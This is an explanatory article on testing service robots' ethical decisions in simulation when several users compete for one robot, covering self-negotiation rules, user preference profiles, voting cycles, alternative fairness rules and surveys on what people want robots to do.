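# Simulation-based testing of robot ethical decisions with multiple users

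## What is being tested, and why in simulation

Service robots guide people, carry things and answer questions in malls, airports, hospitals and care homes, where one robot often has several people to serve at once. Simulation-based testing of their ethical decisions means running a robot's decision program through invented encounters on a computer and checking whom it puts first, before it makes such choices among real people. For example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who is in a hurry and has a small child with her, to a bathroom. Bob, an elderly man, stops the robot and asks it to take him to the pharmacy. The robot can lead only one of them, so it must either continue with Alice or leave her to go with Bob. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene and proposes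 a way for one robot to settle such conflicts by itself.

Engineers have mostly treated interruptions as a scheduling problem, to which they apply fixed priorities or a central controller. A scheduler could settle this case too, by minimizing the sum of Alice's and Bob's arrival times. Suppose the bathroom is two minutes away and the pharmacy six, ignoring the walk between them. If Alice goes first, she arrives after two minutes and Bob after eight, for a total of ten. If Bob goes first, the total is fourteen, so the robot takes Alice first. If the two distances were swapped, it would take Bob first and leave a parent with a small child who needs a bathroom waiting, even though nothing about the people had changed. Adding up minutes also treats a minute of Alice's time as worth the same as a minute of Bob's, which is itself a view about what the robot owes each of them. The choice is an ethical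 one as well as a scheduling one because whoever comes second loses something, and how much depends on things a timetable leaves out, such as how long Bob can comfortably stand.

### Whose view the robot follows

In most robots with built-in ethics, the designers choose the ethical view. For instance, some researchers give the robot a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and have it simulate the outcomes of its options before it picks one. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, object that no universal ethic exists for designers to write down, and that a robot acting on someone's behalf should consider that person's moral beliefs. Their system works with pairs of robots that each consider the beliefs of the one person they assist, while the mall robot considers the beliefs of several people at once.

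A middle way is for ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users to draw up a robot's rules together. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process, using the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of the rules, which the person on the floor cannot change, is that the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person does not assent.

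An ethical preference is a person's view of whom or what the robot should put first in a given situation. To put these views in a form that a program can use, both preference-based systems break them down into dispositions, single graded items such as "give precedence to elderly people". In the mall example, each disposition has a rank from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest, and a user's full set of ranked dispositions is their ethical profile. A profile can favor other people over the user. Bob gives elderly people like himself a 4 and people with a small child a 5, so he would put a parent first. The ranks also apply equally to everyone, so a user who cares about urgency has to count a stranger's urgency as much as their own.

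Each user's status, meaning the conditions that are true of that user now, determines which ranks matter. Alice has a small child with her and is in a hurry, and Bob is elderly. Users declare some conditions through an app, and the robot can infer or check others, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that someone is about to miss a flight. Alice's strongest rank, a 5 for people with health conditions, has no effect in the mall because neither she nor Bob reports a health condition.

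Context means the surroundings that are relevant to the decision, and ranks can change with it. Memon and colleagues illustrate this with another Alice and Bob. Alice is an injured athlete and Bob is an elderly traveller, and each is in a wheelchair and has a robot. At an airport, where Bob is late for his flight and the lift has room for only one wheelchair, Bob goes first. In a narrow hospital corridor, Alice goes first because Bob's profile for hospitals gives priority to an injured person's medical needs over his own.

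This scheme has at least two limits. First, designers still write the list of dispositions, and Reichert and colleagues concede that designers may build their own ethics into it without noticing. None of the six dispositions in the mall example favors the person who asked first, so a user who believes in queueing cannot record that preference. Second, only users have profiles. A user is someone whose request the robot can serve, while a bystander is someone the robot affects who has made no request and given it no preferences. Alice's child is therefore a bystander, although the child's need is a large part of the case for helping Alice.

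Profiles operate inside legal limits, which both robot papers describe using terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In the robot papers, hard ethics means the laws and rules that bind every decision, and soft ethics means the personal preferences that apply within them. Floridi (2018) defines the terms differently in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*. There, hard ethics is the moral reasoning that makes or changes the law, as in the dismantling of apartheid, so it can condemn a law that is in force. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do over and above what the law requires, within the bounds of human rights. Someone who ranks anxious people at 1 because they are a nuisance has expressed a preference, which the robot papers count as soft ethics, but has not made the moral judgement that Floridi's definition requires.

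The simplified version suits a programmer because a law can become a check that runs before the robot looks at any profile. But both papers also count first-come-first-served as hard ethics, though it is more a queueing custom than a law. They use it as the fallback when the profiles yield no agreement.

### Three separate questions

To test such a robot, a tester invents users, called personas, each with a stated profile and status. A scenario specifies where the personas are, what they request and what the robot is doing when it meets them. Each scenario also has an expected answer, often called the ground truth, which is the decision the robot should reach.

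Reichert and colleagues worked out the expected answer by hand from the personas' profiles and statuses. A robot that matches it has followed its decision rule, the procedure that turns profiles, statuses and context into a choice, but shoppers may still dislike that choice. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that a product complies with its written requirements, while validation shows that it serves its purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation for a systems engineering symposium, extend validation to whether the requirements themselves properly represent what the customer needs. The mall robot's central requirement is its decision rule, so part of the validation can start before the robot is built.

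Verification checks whether the robot follows its decision rule. A program might attach Bob's status to Alice's profile, or mistakenly read a rank of 1 as the top rank, and scenarios with known answers will usually expose such faults. But the rule must be possible to follow, and Calinescu and colleagues show how easily a sensible set of rules can fail this requirement. Their care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must hold off calling for a while when a fallen person does not assent. If the fallen person refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot cannot obey both rules. Their process checks for such conflicts before the rules are built into the robot.

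A robot can follow its rule perfectly and still not do what users want. The mall robot's rule adds up the ranks of whatever conditions apply. Alice ranks urgency at 3, crowd anxiety at 3 and health conditions at 5, so the rule puts an anxious person in a hurry (6) ahead of a person with a health condition (5). Alice might agree with that, or she might have meant health conditions to outrank any combination of lesser concerns. Only she can say which, and we can't find out by checking the program against the rule.

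What users want may be illegal or unethical. If most shoppers wanted the robot to serve people of their own nationality first, a robot could perfectly follow a rule that captured that wish, and the result would still be discrimination. Other cases are less obvious. Alice gives disabled people a 2, and a robot that kept disabled customers waiting because of many such profiles could conflict with equality law. Validation in the engineers' sense covers some of this, because regulators and bystanders are stakeholders too. But it checks only whether a product meets people's expectations. Determining whether those expectations are defensible takes legal and moral argument, which a survey of users cannot replace.

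### Why the first tests are simulated

Testing in a real mall whether a robot abandons parents it should stay with requires letting it abandon some. This is the clearest reason to start in simulation, and it is specific to decisions of this kind. A robot that chooses the wrong person can do harm without touching anyone.

Physical safety is another reason to test in simulation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) warns that a robot running an untested program among people can injure them and damage its surroundings. The people in these scenarios are often especially vulnerable to a robot's mistakes. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), caregivers put residents' safety first, and the study adds that even an unexpected fright could endanger such vulnerable people. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues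 (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend simulation as a low-risk way to find out how a system fails before residents or staff encounter it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) likewise recommends that tests of harmful failures start in simulation, and that the physical tests that follow use harmless substitutes, a stopping procedure and an independent person who can step in.

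*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that trials on hardware take time and money and are sometimes not permitted. Screening programs in simulation catches errors cheaply and leaves fewer risky trials to run. Of the 82 developers who answered the survey in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), 85% already used simulation for testing.

Simulation also makes tests repeatable. No encounter in a real mall happens the same way twice. Even in a laboratory, lighting, background and sensor noise make it hard to rerun an experiment under identical settings, which *A Survey* (2025), a review of physical simulators for robotics, counts among the main obstacles to collecting robot data. People hired to act out a scene may also behave stiffly and unnaturally, as *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulated test bench for robots that move among pedestrians, points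 out. In simulation, a tester can replay the scene exactly and change one thing, such as swapping the roles so that the robot is already guiding Bob when Alice interrupts, or removing Alice's hurry but keeping the child. The tester can then attribute any difference in the robot's decision to that change.

With the six conditions of the mall example, each either true or false, a person can have 64 different statuses. Two people can have 4,096 combinations of statuses, or 8,192 if it matters who interrupted whom, and these counts don't include variation in anyone's ranks. Many of these combinations will rarely occur in a real mall, but a simulator can produce them on demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* notes that a very large field study can also catch rare events often enough to analyse them, but those studies are the most expensive and potentially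 the most dangerous kind.

Much of this can be tested without a simulated mall, because the choice between Alice and Bob depends on profiles, statuses and context, which are entries in a file. A tester can run thousands of these choices from the file alone. A full simulator, in which a robot moves and programmed people walk and react, becomes useful when the decision depends on what the robot perceives or on what happens during the task.

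Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, place simulation between two other methods. Mathematical proof can cover every possible state, but only in a simplified model of the system. Experiments with a real robot and real people are the most realistic, but time, money, safety and ethics limit how many can be run. Simulation tests only a sample of the possible states, but it includes more physical detail than a proof can handle and allows far more runs than experiments do. Webster and colleagues also observe that subjective requirements, such as whether a user is satisfied, are hard to write as checks in a program. Simulation is therefore best suited to testing whether the robot follows its rule, and much weaker at testing whether people want what the rule produces.

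### From decision rule to field test

Testing starts with the decision rule, because the rule determines what the tester has to ask people. A rule that adds up ranks requires people to rank their options, whereas a rule that always serves the most urgent case requires a way to grade urgency. The tester then collects preferences, ideally from the kind of people who will use the robot, and writes scenarios with expected answers. Finally, the tester runs the scenarios in simulation and counts how often the robot's decision matches the expected answer.

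When two methods disagree, Webster and colleagues look for the fault in the model of the system and the wording of the requirement, as well as in the robot's program. They leave the order of methods open so that a finding from one can correct another. Calinescu and colleagues add that nobody should build the robot if no stable combination of rules and capabilities emerges.

Tests with people come after simulation. In the sequence that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose for aged care, a robot must do well in simulation before it moves to the laboratory, but good simulation results prove nothing about its reliability in the real world. Representative users then try the robot in closely controlled laboratory trials. Early checks include the emergency stop and recovery from faults. Pilot studies follow, lasting weeks or months in the place where the robot is to work. The final stage is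 long-term deployment, which runs long enough to distinguish the appeal of a new machine from any lasting usefulness to residents and staff.

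## How a robot decides between several users

Reichert and colleagues call their mall robot's decision rule self-negotiation. It adapts the alternating-offers protocol, a standard procedure from automated bargaining in which one program proposes a deal and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. The mall robot plays both parts. It makes an offer for Bob and evaluates it with Alice's profile, then makes an offer for Alice and evaluates it with Bob's. Each offer amounts to a request to be served first, supported by one or more facts about the person it is made for.

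### The self-negotiation rule

The robot starts with both users' ranks, which in the mall example are as follows.

| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Alice's status activates "small child" and "urgency", and Bob's activates "elderly". The designers also decide in advance which dispositions each goal affects, so a trip to the pharmacy could involve conditions that a trip to the bathroom does not. The ethical impact of serving someone is the sum of the ranks that one person's profile gives to the activated conditions. By Alice's ranks, serving Alice scores 4 + 3 = 7 and serving Bob scores 2. By Bob's ranks, serving Alice scores 5 + 3 = 8 and serving Bob scores 4.

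An offer consists of a goal and some of the conditions that are true of the user. A user's first offer reveals one condition, and each later offer adds one more. The interrupting user always goes first. The robot then works out the utility of the offer, using only the ranks of the user who receives it:

utility = score of the conditions in the offer − score of the receiver's complete status

The result determines the next step:

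- **Accept** if the utility is above zero. The user who made the offer gets the robot.
- **Reject** if the utility is zero or less and the offer reveals fewer conditions than the receiver has. The receiver then makes a counter-offer.
- **Quit** in all other cases.

If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served, and keeps serving the person it is already with. An emergency covered by hard ethics can override the negotiation at any time. Users may also withhold a condition, but the robot then doesn't take it into account, so they may lose their place.

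The rule adds ranks together, so their size matters as well as their order, and users are assigning points even if they think they are only sorting a list. Alice's profile puts an anxious person in a hurry ahead of someone with a health condition, by 6 to 5. If she had ranked urgency and crowd anxiety at 2 each, health conditions would still rank above both, but the person with the health condition would come first, by 5 to 4.

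### Alice and Bob, worked through

Bob interrupts, so the robot makes the first offer for him and reveals that he is elderly. In Alice's profile, this scores 2 and her own status scores 7, so the utility is −5 and the robot rejects the offer. Alice has two conditions and Bob's offer revealed only one, so she can reply. The robot reveals that she has a small child. In Bob's profile, this scores 5 and his own status scores 4, so the utility is +1 and the robot accepts the offer. It continues to the bathroom with Alice without ever revealing that she is in a hurry.

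Each of these comparisons uses one person's scale. The robot never compares Alice's 4 for small children with Bob's 4 for elderly people, since a 4 may not mean the same thing to both of them. A user therefore gains no advantage by ranking everything high. A profile of all 5s produces the same decisions as a profile of all 1s, because in both cases the sum depends only on the number of conditions.

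Users can still benefit from ranking selectively, though. Bob knows he will be elderly on every visit. If he ranked elderly people at 5 and everyone else at 1, a person with all five other conditions would score 5 in his profile, which only ties his own score. He would never give way to anyone who was not also elderly, and he would keep the robot whenever he had it first. The robot can verify some conditions, but it can't check whether a rank is sincere. Reichert and colleagues assume cooperative users and leave fully strategic ones to future work.

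The rule also ignores how far the robot has got with its current task, so an interruption at the bathroom door counts the same as one at the start of the trip. Reichert and colleagues suggest that a robot could require a slightly higher score from the interrupting user when the current user is less willing to stop, for instance because the task is nearly done. They also assume for now that the robot can safely drop any task, which would not be true of a robot supporting someone on a staircase.

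### Two robots with one user each

Self-negotiation builds on RobEthiChor, the two-robot system by Memon and colleagues. The robots negotiate when both need something that only one can use at a time, such as the airport elevator. They decide only who goes first, and their destinations stay the same. The other robot waits, finds another elevator or plans a different route.

In the airport example, Alice, who is injured, ranks elderly people at 2, injured people at 3 and people in an emergency at 5. Bob's robot first reveals that he is elderly. Alice's complete status scores 4 in her profile. Her injury accounts for 3, and the other 1 must be for her fear of flying, although the published table of ranks has no entry for it. The utility is 2 − 4 = −2, so Alice's robot refuses and reveals her injury. Bob's robot also refuses and adds that his flight is about to board. His two conditions now score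 2 + 5 = 7 against Alice's 4, so her robot gives way.

In RobEthiChor, each robot reveals conditions in a set order, starting with the one its own user ranks highest. A robot with no more conditions to reveal sends an empty offer, which keeps the exchange going until the other robot has also run out. Talks therefore fail only if neither profile favors the other person after both robots have revealed everything. This happened in about a quarter of the runs in which Memon and colleagues tested the system on invented users, and the robots must then fall back on the default.

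The scoring also differs slightly. In RobEthiChor, if a task works against a disposition, its rank counts as negative. Self-negotiation only adds ranks, so a robot using it can't account for the harm that serving one person would do to another.

### One robot with both profiles

With a single robot, the question is whose errand the robot runs rather than who uses the elevator first, but the larger change is in privacy. In RobEthiChor, a profile never leaves its owner's robot. The other robot learns only the conditions revealed in offers and deletes them afterwards. The robots reveal one condition at a time, so an early agreement keeps the remaining conditions private.

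The mall robot has both users' profiles and complete statuses from the start. Reichert and colleagues keep them in separate software components and load the interrupting user's data only when the interruption occurs. After the decision, the robot deletes the data of the user it did not choose and keeps the other user's data until the errand ends. These measures stop users from learning about each other through the robot's messages and limit how long the robot stores their data. But for a short time the robot holds sensitive facts about two people, and a fault or an intruder could expose both.

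The robot's decision can also reveal information about another user. Alice's status scores 7 in her own profile, and no single condition ranks above 5. If the robot leaves her for a stranger after a negotiation, she can work out that the stranger has at least two of the listed conditions.

Since the robot has all the data, it could skip the rounds and compare the two complete statuses once with each profile. A tester can make the same comparison by hand to find the result the rule should produce. A tie counts as putting oneself first, because the robot accepts only offers with a utility above zero.

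| Alice's profile favors | Bob's profile favors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Alice | Bob | no agreement, so first come, first served |
| Bob | Alice | whoever's offer succeeds first |

In the last row, Alice's only condition is her small child, Bob's is his age, and each ranks the other's condition above their own. Whoever interrupts gets the robot, because the other user's profile accepts the first offer. Nothing in the published rule prevents Alice from interrupting Bob a moment after he has interrupted her and taking the robot back. Reichert and colleagues report that swapping roles did not change the outcome for any pair of their invented users, so they probably did not test a pair like this one.

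The stepwise procedure can also miss an agreement that the full comparison would find, because self-negotiation has no empty offers. Suppose the robot is guiding Bob when Alice interrupts, and it reveals her hurry first. In Bob's profile, urgency scores 3 against his own 4, so the offer fails. Because Bob has only one condition, the robot then quits under the formula and stays with Bob by default. Yet by Bob's own ranks, Alice's complete status scores 8 against his 4, and he would have given way if the robot had mentioned the child first.

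Reichert and colleagues don't say in which order their robot reveals conditions. If it follows RobEthiChor and starts with the condition its user ranks highest, Alice's child comes first and the problem doesn't occur in this example. It does occur if Alice has a health condition instead of being in a hurry. She ranks health conditions at 5, above small children, but Bob ranks them at only 3, so the argument she considers strongest fails and the robot stops negotiating before it mentions the child. Errors of this kind always favor the person who already has the robot. The description of the software also leaves the stopping rule unclear, because it says the negotiation ends when "no offers remain", which could mean the offers of one user or of both. A tester has to check the program to see which rule the robot follows.

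### Three users

Reichert and colleagues say their framework can handle more than two users, but their correctness tests cover only pairs. For larger groups, they propose to negotiate each pair separately and then combine the results using a policy that someone still has to design. They mention one hard case, in which several interrupting users agree on who should go first but the current user disagrees.

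Pairwise results can fail in a more basic way. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published finding. Users A, B and C have one condition each, which we can call a, b and c, and they rank the three conditions like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ranks | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B's ranks | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C's ranks | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A and B both rank b above a, so B goes before A. B and C both rank c above b, so C goes before B. But C and A both rank a above c, so A goes before C. Each pair agrees on their order, but whomever the robot serves first, someone else has a better claim.

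The robot's choice then depends on the order of events. If it first chooses between two users and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, whichever pair it starts with. If users can interrupt at any moment, B takes the robot from A, C takes it from B, and A takes it back from C, so no one makes progress.

Asking everyone to vote on each pair doesn't settle the order. C would put A before B, but A and B outvote C. The other two pairs are also decided two to one, and the results form a cycle. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Adding up everyone's ranks doesn't help either, because the conditions tie with a total of 10 each.

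All three could also negotiate together. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the most widely used procedure for this, the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol, in which any party may accept the latest proposal or make a new one. If a deal needs everyone's consent, every proposal here fails because B refuses to let A go first, C refuses to let B go first, and A refuses to let C go first. The robot then falls back on its default again.

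If three people each had one condition and ranked the three conditions at random without ties, about one group in 108 would form such a cycle. The default creates additional cycles. Suppose C ranks c at 5 and a at 4, so that A and C no longer agree. If A arrived first, the queue still puts A before C and completes the cycle. Randomly generated groups might contain few cycles, so it is safer for testers to construct some on purpose.

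Engineers have not settled how a system should negotiate ethically among many parties. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists this as an open research direction and raises the question of how a system can include people its decision affects only indirectly without becoming too slow to act. Self-negotiation does not include these people.

### Queues and fixed priorities

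The simplest alternative is a queue, in which the robot finishes helping Alice before it helps Bob, whoever they are. A fixed priority list adds an order of urgency, for example medical need before small children and small children before old age, and uses arrival time to break ties. Each person has one place in one order, so three users can't form a cycle, and a tester can read the expected answer from the list. The robot also needs no user profiles. However, the designers' ranking applies to everyone, and a person near the bottom may wait indefinitely while higher-ranked people keep arriving.

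Self-negotiation falls back on a queue, so a tester should run a plain queue on the same scenarios for comparison. The queue would also keep the robot with Alice in the original mall scene, so a robot whose negotiation program crashed every time would pass that test. Only a scenario in which the interrupting user should win, such as Alice interrupting Bob, can show whether the profiles have any effect.

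### A character set by the designer

A designer can also give the robot a character to apply in any situation. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) do this for a simulated care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. They draw on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn good conduct from good examples. Their robot's character consists of three settings: how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values the resident's wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. The robot's examples come from a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care, who judged what the robot should do in a range of cases. The robot normally follows fixed rules, but it may break one if the most similar cases support doing so and the action fits its character.

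Ramanayake and Nallur test the robot on a dilemma about medication. A resident puts off a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot sees that the resident has not taken the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but reduces their autonomy. It can just record the missed dose, which preserves the resident's autonomy but risks their health, or it can remind the resident again. One of its fixed rules requires it to alert the care worker. The simulation combined three levels of medical importance with either no or two previously missed doses, and ran each of the six cases with four different characters.

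The robots' characters affected their decisions only when the stakes were low or moderate. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk gave further reminders and then recorded the missed dose. A robot that valued autonomy equally but was cautious kept reminding the resident. A robot that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker after the resident had twice acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine. With a vital medicine such as insulin, all four alerted the care worker the first time this happened, because the practitioner's cases agreed with the rule. They did the same for blood pressure medicine after two missed doses.

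Two ethicists, but no residents, rated each robot's behavior in each case from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so a high rating partly means that the robot behaved consistently. In one case, two robots with different characters both kept reminding the resident, and one ethicist gave one robot a 3 and the other a 2. In another case, the same ethicist marked down the two robots whose characters put the most weight on autonomy, because they followed the practitioner's view instead of showing more respect for autonomy.

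For a mall or hospital, a single character would be much easier to test than thousands of profiles, and the manager could choose it openly and take responsibility for it. However, the medication robot weighs competing values for only one resident, and it would need further rules to choose between two people. Its settings are also coarse. Each one works as a simple threshold, so some combinations of behavior are impossible, as Ramanayake and Nallur note. For example, no setting makes the robot strict about the painkiller and lenient about the blood pressure medicine.

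### Weighing several people's values at once

Sometimes the robot only has to find a way of acting that suits several users, instead of choosing between them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) deals with such conflicts, for instance when one user wants the robot to move fast and another wants it to move slowly. Its system turns the users' preferences and the needs of the task into arguments, and calculates which preference is strongest given how the arguments support or weaken each other. The system decides how the robot performs an action and leaves the choice of action to another program, so it could set the robot's pace on the way to the bathroom but not choose between going there and going to the pharmacy.

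*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) scores every available action by its effect on everyone concerned. Its example is a phone app that decides who to share its owner's location with. Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank enjoys telling people where he is, Harold wants privacy, and Frank has promised to keep his mother Grace informed. The app can tell everyone, tell common friends or tell only Grace.

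For each value that each person holds, the app calculates how far an option falls short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the shortfall by the weight that the person gives to the value. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, while Harold gives privacy a weight of 4. The app then looks at the total shortfall and at the largest single one:

| Option | Total shortfall | Largest single shortfall | Combined score (lower is better) |
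|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Tell common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Tell only Grace | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The combined score rescales both columns to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Telling everyone would produce the smallest total, but Harold would bear nearly all of it, so the app tells only Grace. Ajmeri and colleagues base this on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible.

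This method scores each option once, so it can produce a tie but never a cycle. However, it adds different people's numbers together, which self-negotiation avoids. Harold gets his way because his 4 counts for twice as much as Frank's 2. If Harold had given privacy a 2, the app would have told everyone. Users therefore have a reason to exaggerate their numbers.

The arithmetic also fits Rawls less well than it seems to. The app looks for the largest shortfall on a single value, not for the person who loses most overall. If it tells only Grace, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, or 5 in total. If it tells everyone, Harold loses 4. Measured by person, the worst-off does better when the app tells everyone, and that option also has the smallest total loss. Frank's loss looks small only because it is spread over three values. A test that only checked the program against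 its formula would not reveal this.

Ajmeri and colleagues tested their rule in a simulated society of 580 agents, whose attitudes came from a survey of 58 university students. They compared it with three simpler rules: follow the phone owner's wishes, choose the most private option, or go with the majority. In a society with mixed attitudes, the worst experience in an interaction averaged −0.57 under their rule, compared with −1.14 for following the owner, −1.15 for majority choice and −1.55 for maximum privacy. The average experience was also slightly better, at 1.31 against 1.28 for majority choice, the next best rule. In this simulation, protecting the worst-off person thus left the others almost as well off. In a society of people who cared little about privacy, majority choice gave a better average experience, but only by 0.004.

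These figures depend on how the simulation measures experience. The researchers chose the numbers to reflect the students' survey answers, and assumed that people are happiest when the app picks their preferred option. No student used the app or said how fairly it had treated them.

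## Finding out what users want the robot to do

Any rule that gives users a say needs numbers collected from them. Researchers can ask people to rank general statements, judge described cases, choose between two people or reach agreement in a group. A robot can also learn from users' reactions to its decisions. The choice of method matters because the same person can give inconsistent answers.

### Ranking statements and judging cases

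Ranking is the fastest method. The mall robot needs only six ranks for each context, and users can read their own profiles and correct them. Reichert and colleagues define a profile as a partial order, which would let Alice leave two dispositions uncompared if she had no view on them. But their scale from 1 to 5 requires her to give every disposition a number, and the decision rule then doesn't distinguish a guess from a firm conviction.

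A user who ranks "elderly people" has to imagine which elderly people are meant. Suppose Dana gives them a 5, and gives people with a small child and people in a hurry a 3 each. A researcher then describes a case in which an elderly man wants to go to the pharmacy and a mother in a hurry wants to take her toddler to the bathroom. Dana chooses the mother. Her choice fits her ranks even though she ranked elderly people highest, because the rule adds the ranks that apply to each person, giving the mother 6 and the man 5.

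Now the researcher removes the hurry. The man should go first according to Dana's ranks, by 5 to 3, but she still chooses the mother. When the researcher asks why, she says the man can sit down and wait, while a toddler can't. She had pictured someone frail when she filled in her profile. She cares about who is able to wait, which is not on the list of dispositions.

Concrete cases expose such gaps, but their details can also mislead. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) includes a case in which a companion robot can give one ten-minute therapy session, either to a 10-year-old autistic child or to a 70-year-old grandparent with dementia, both of whom urgently need support. Someone who picks the child may care about youth, or may think that ten minutes of therapy helps with autism more than with dementia. To study the effect of age alone, a researcher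 has to describe both people as having the same condition.

Pairwise choices are a systematic version of this method. The researcher shows many pairs of people with varying conditions, asks who should come first in each pair, and calculates the weights that best explain the choices. A common choice for this calculation is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing one person over another equals the difference between their total weights. If Dana puts a parent with a small child before an elderly person in three out of four otherwise equal cases, the odds are 3 to 1, so "small child" outweighs "elderly" by log 3, or about 1.1. Dana never has to come up with a number. However, the method can require many questions, since the 64 possible statuses in the mall example form 2,016 pairs. Researchers often divide the questions among many people, as on the Moral Machine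 website, which has collected over 40 million choices about runaway cars, but they can't use pooled answers to fill in one user's profile.

Feedback can correct a profile over time. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) proposes starting from a questionnaire and using people's feedback to work out their dispositions. In a mall, more of the feedback would probably come from people the robot leaves behind, because they have more reason to complain than the people it serves. People also still disagree after experience with a robot. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two versions of a robot's behavior. The researchers expected them to favor the second, but 14 preferred the first, 15 preferred the second, and 3 had no clear preference.

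### What surveys about robots have found

The Open Roboethics initiative made an early attempt to collect preferences and put them into a working robot. The think tank wanted users, industry, policymakers and academics to help shape robots' behavior. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes the initiative's pilot study, in which a robot carrying mail meets a person at an elevator that can't hold both. The team varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already inside, and whether they were empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair. Eight people ranked four possible behaviors in each of the 12 resulting cases. The robot could let the person go first, do nothing, demand the elevator, or explain its errand and ask if the person was in a hurry.

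With ordinary mail, they wanted the robot to give way. With urgent mail, they ranked talking to the person first in every case, even when the person was in a wheelchair. The team used these rankings to train a learning program and ran it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Eight people are too few to represent anyone else, but the result shows how much people's answers depend on the options a researcher offers. The mall robot's profiles cover only whom it should put first, so a user who wants the robot to ask Alice whether she minds waiting can't record that preference.

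Respondents to a later poll were asked a more personal question, whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Their answer depended on who owned the robot, according to the headline of Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* Some argued that people may do what they want with their property. Shoppers don't own the mall's robot, so the preferences people state about their own robots may not apply to it.

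Researchers at Georgia Tech and Pennsylvania State University ran larger surveys on whether a robot may deceive someone for their own good. In the first round, they asked lay people and ethics experts about two scenes: teaching an older adult to sort pills, and playing a board game with a child. Lay people said what they considered right. According to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, the experts instead judged what someone would decide under a given ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) reports that lay people, and experts applying most of the frameworks, were wary of deception in the pill-sorting scene when the learner was doing badly. This agreement doesn't show that the experts themselves would have made the same choice as the public.

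In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues report three further online surveys of American adults from early 2023, with 86, 82 and 78 usable responses. The deceiver was a person in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third survey also added a new scene about swimming, and videos for all the other scenes. In the pill scene, deception meant giving false encouragement to a 70-year-old who was learning to sort medication. In the swimming scene, a teacher broke a promise to catch a child who jumped into the pool. In the game scene, a child or an older adult won because the other player made bad moves on purpose or let them cheat. The table gives the share of answers that accepted deception.

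| Scene | Person, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Answers depended most clearly on the stakes. In most answers, people rejected deception about pills, most often because a mistake could injure or kill. Melo Cruz and colleagues warn that the scenes also differ in other ways, so risk may not explain the whole gap. Their significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every answer as if it came from a different person. The first survey's 613 answers about pills came from only 86 people. This matters for the closer results in the game, but hardly for a majority of three to one.

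The effect of age is harder to separate from the effect of the task. When the learner was calm and doing well, 24 people in the second survey accepted deceiving the child but not the older adult, and only five accepted deceiving the older adult but not the child. But the child was learning to swim, while the older adult was sorting pills. In the board game, where both did the same thing, age made no consistent difference.

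Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a person. But in their surveys, acceptance in the child's game fell from 71% to 51% when a robot replaced the human player. Different people answered each survey, which may account for part of the drop. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues had earlier written in *From HHI to HRI* that it was largely an open question whether judgments about people carry over to robots. A researcher who needs preferences for the mall robot should therefore ask about a robot. The researcher should also ask whom the robot should serve first, because every scene in these surveys has only one person for the robot to help.

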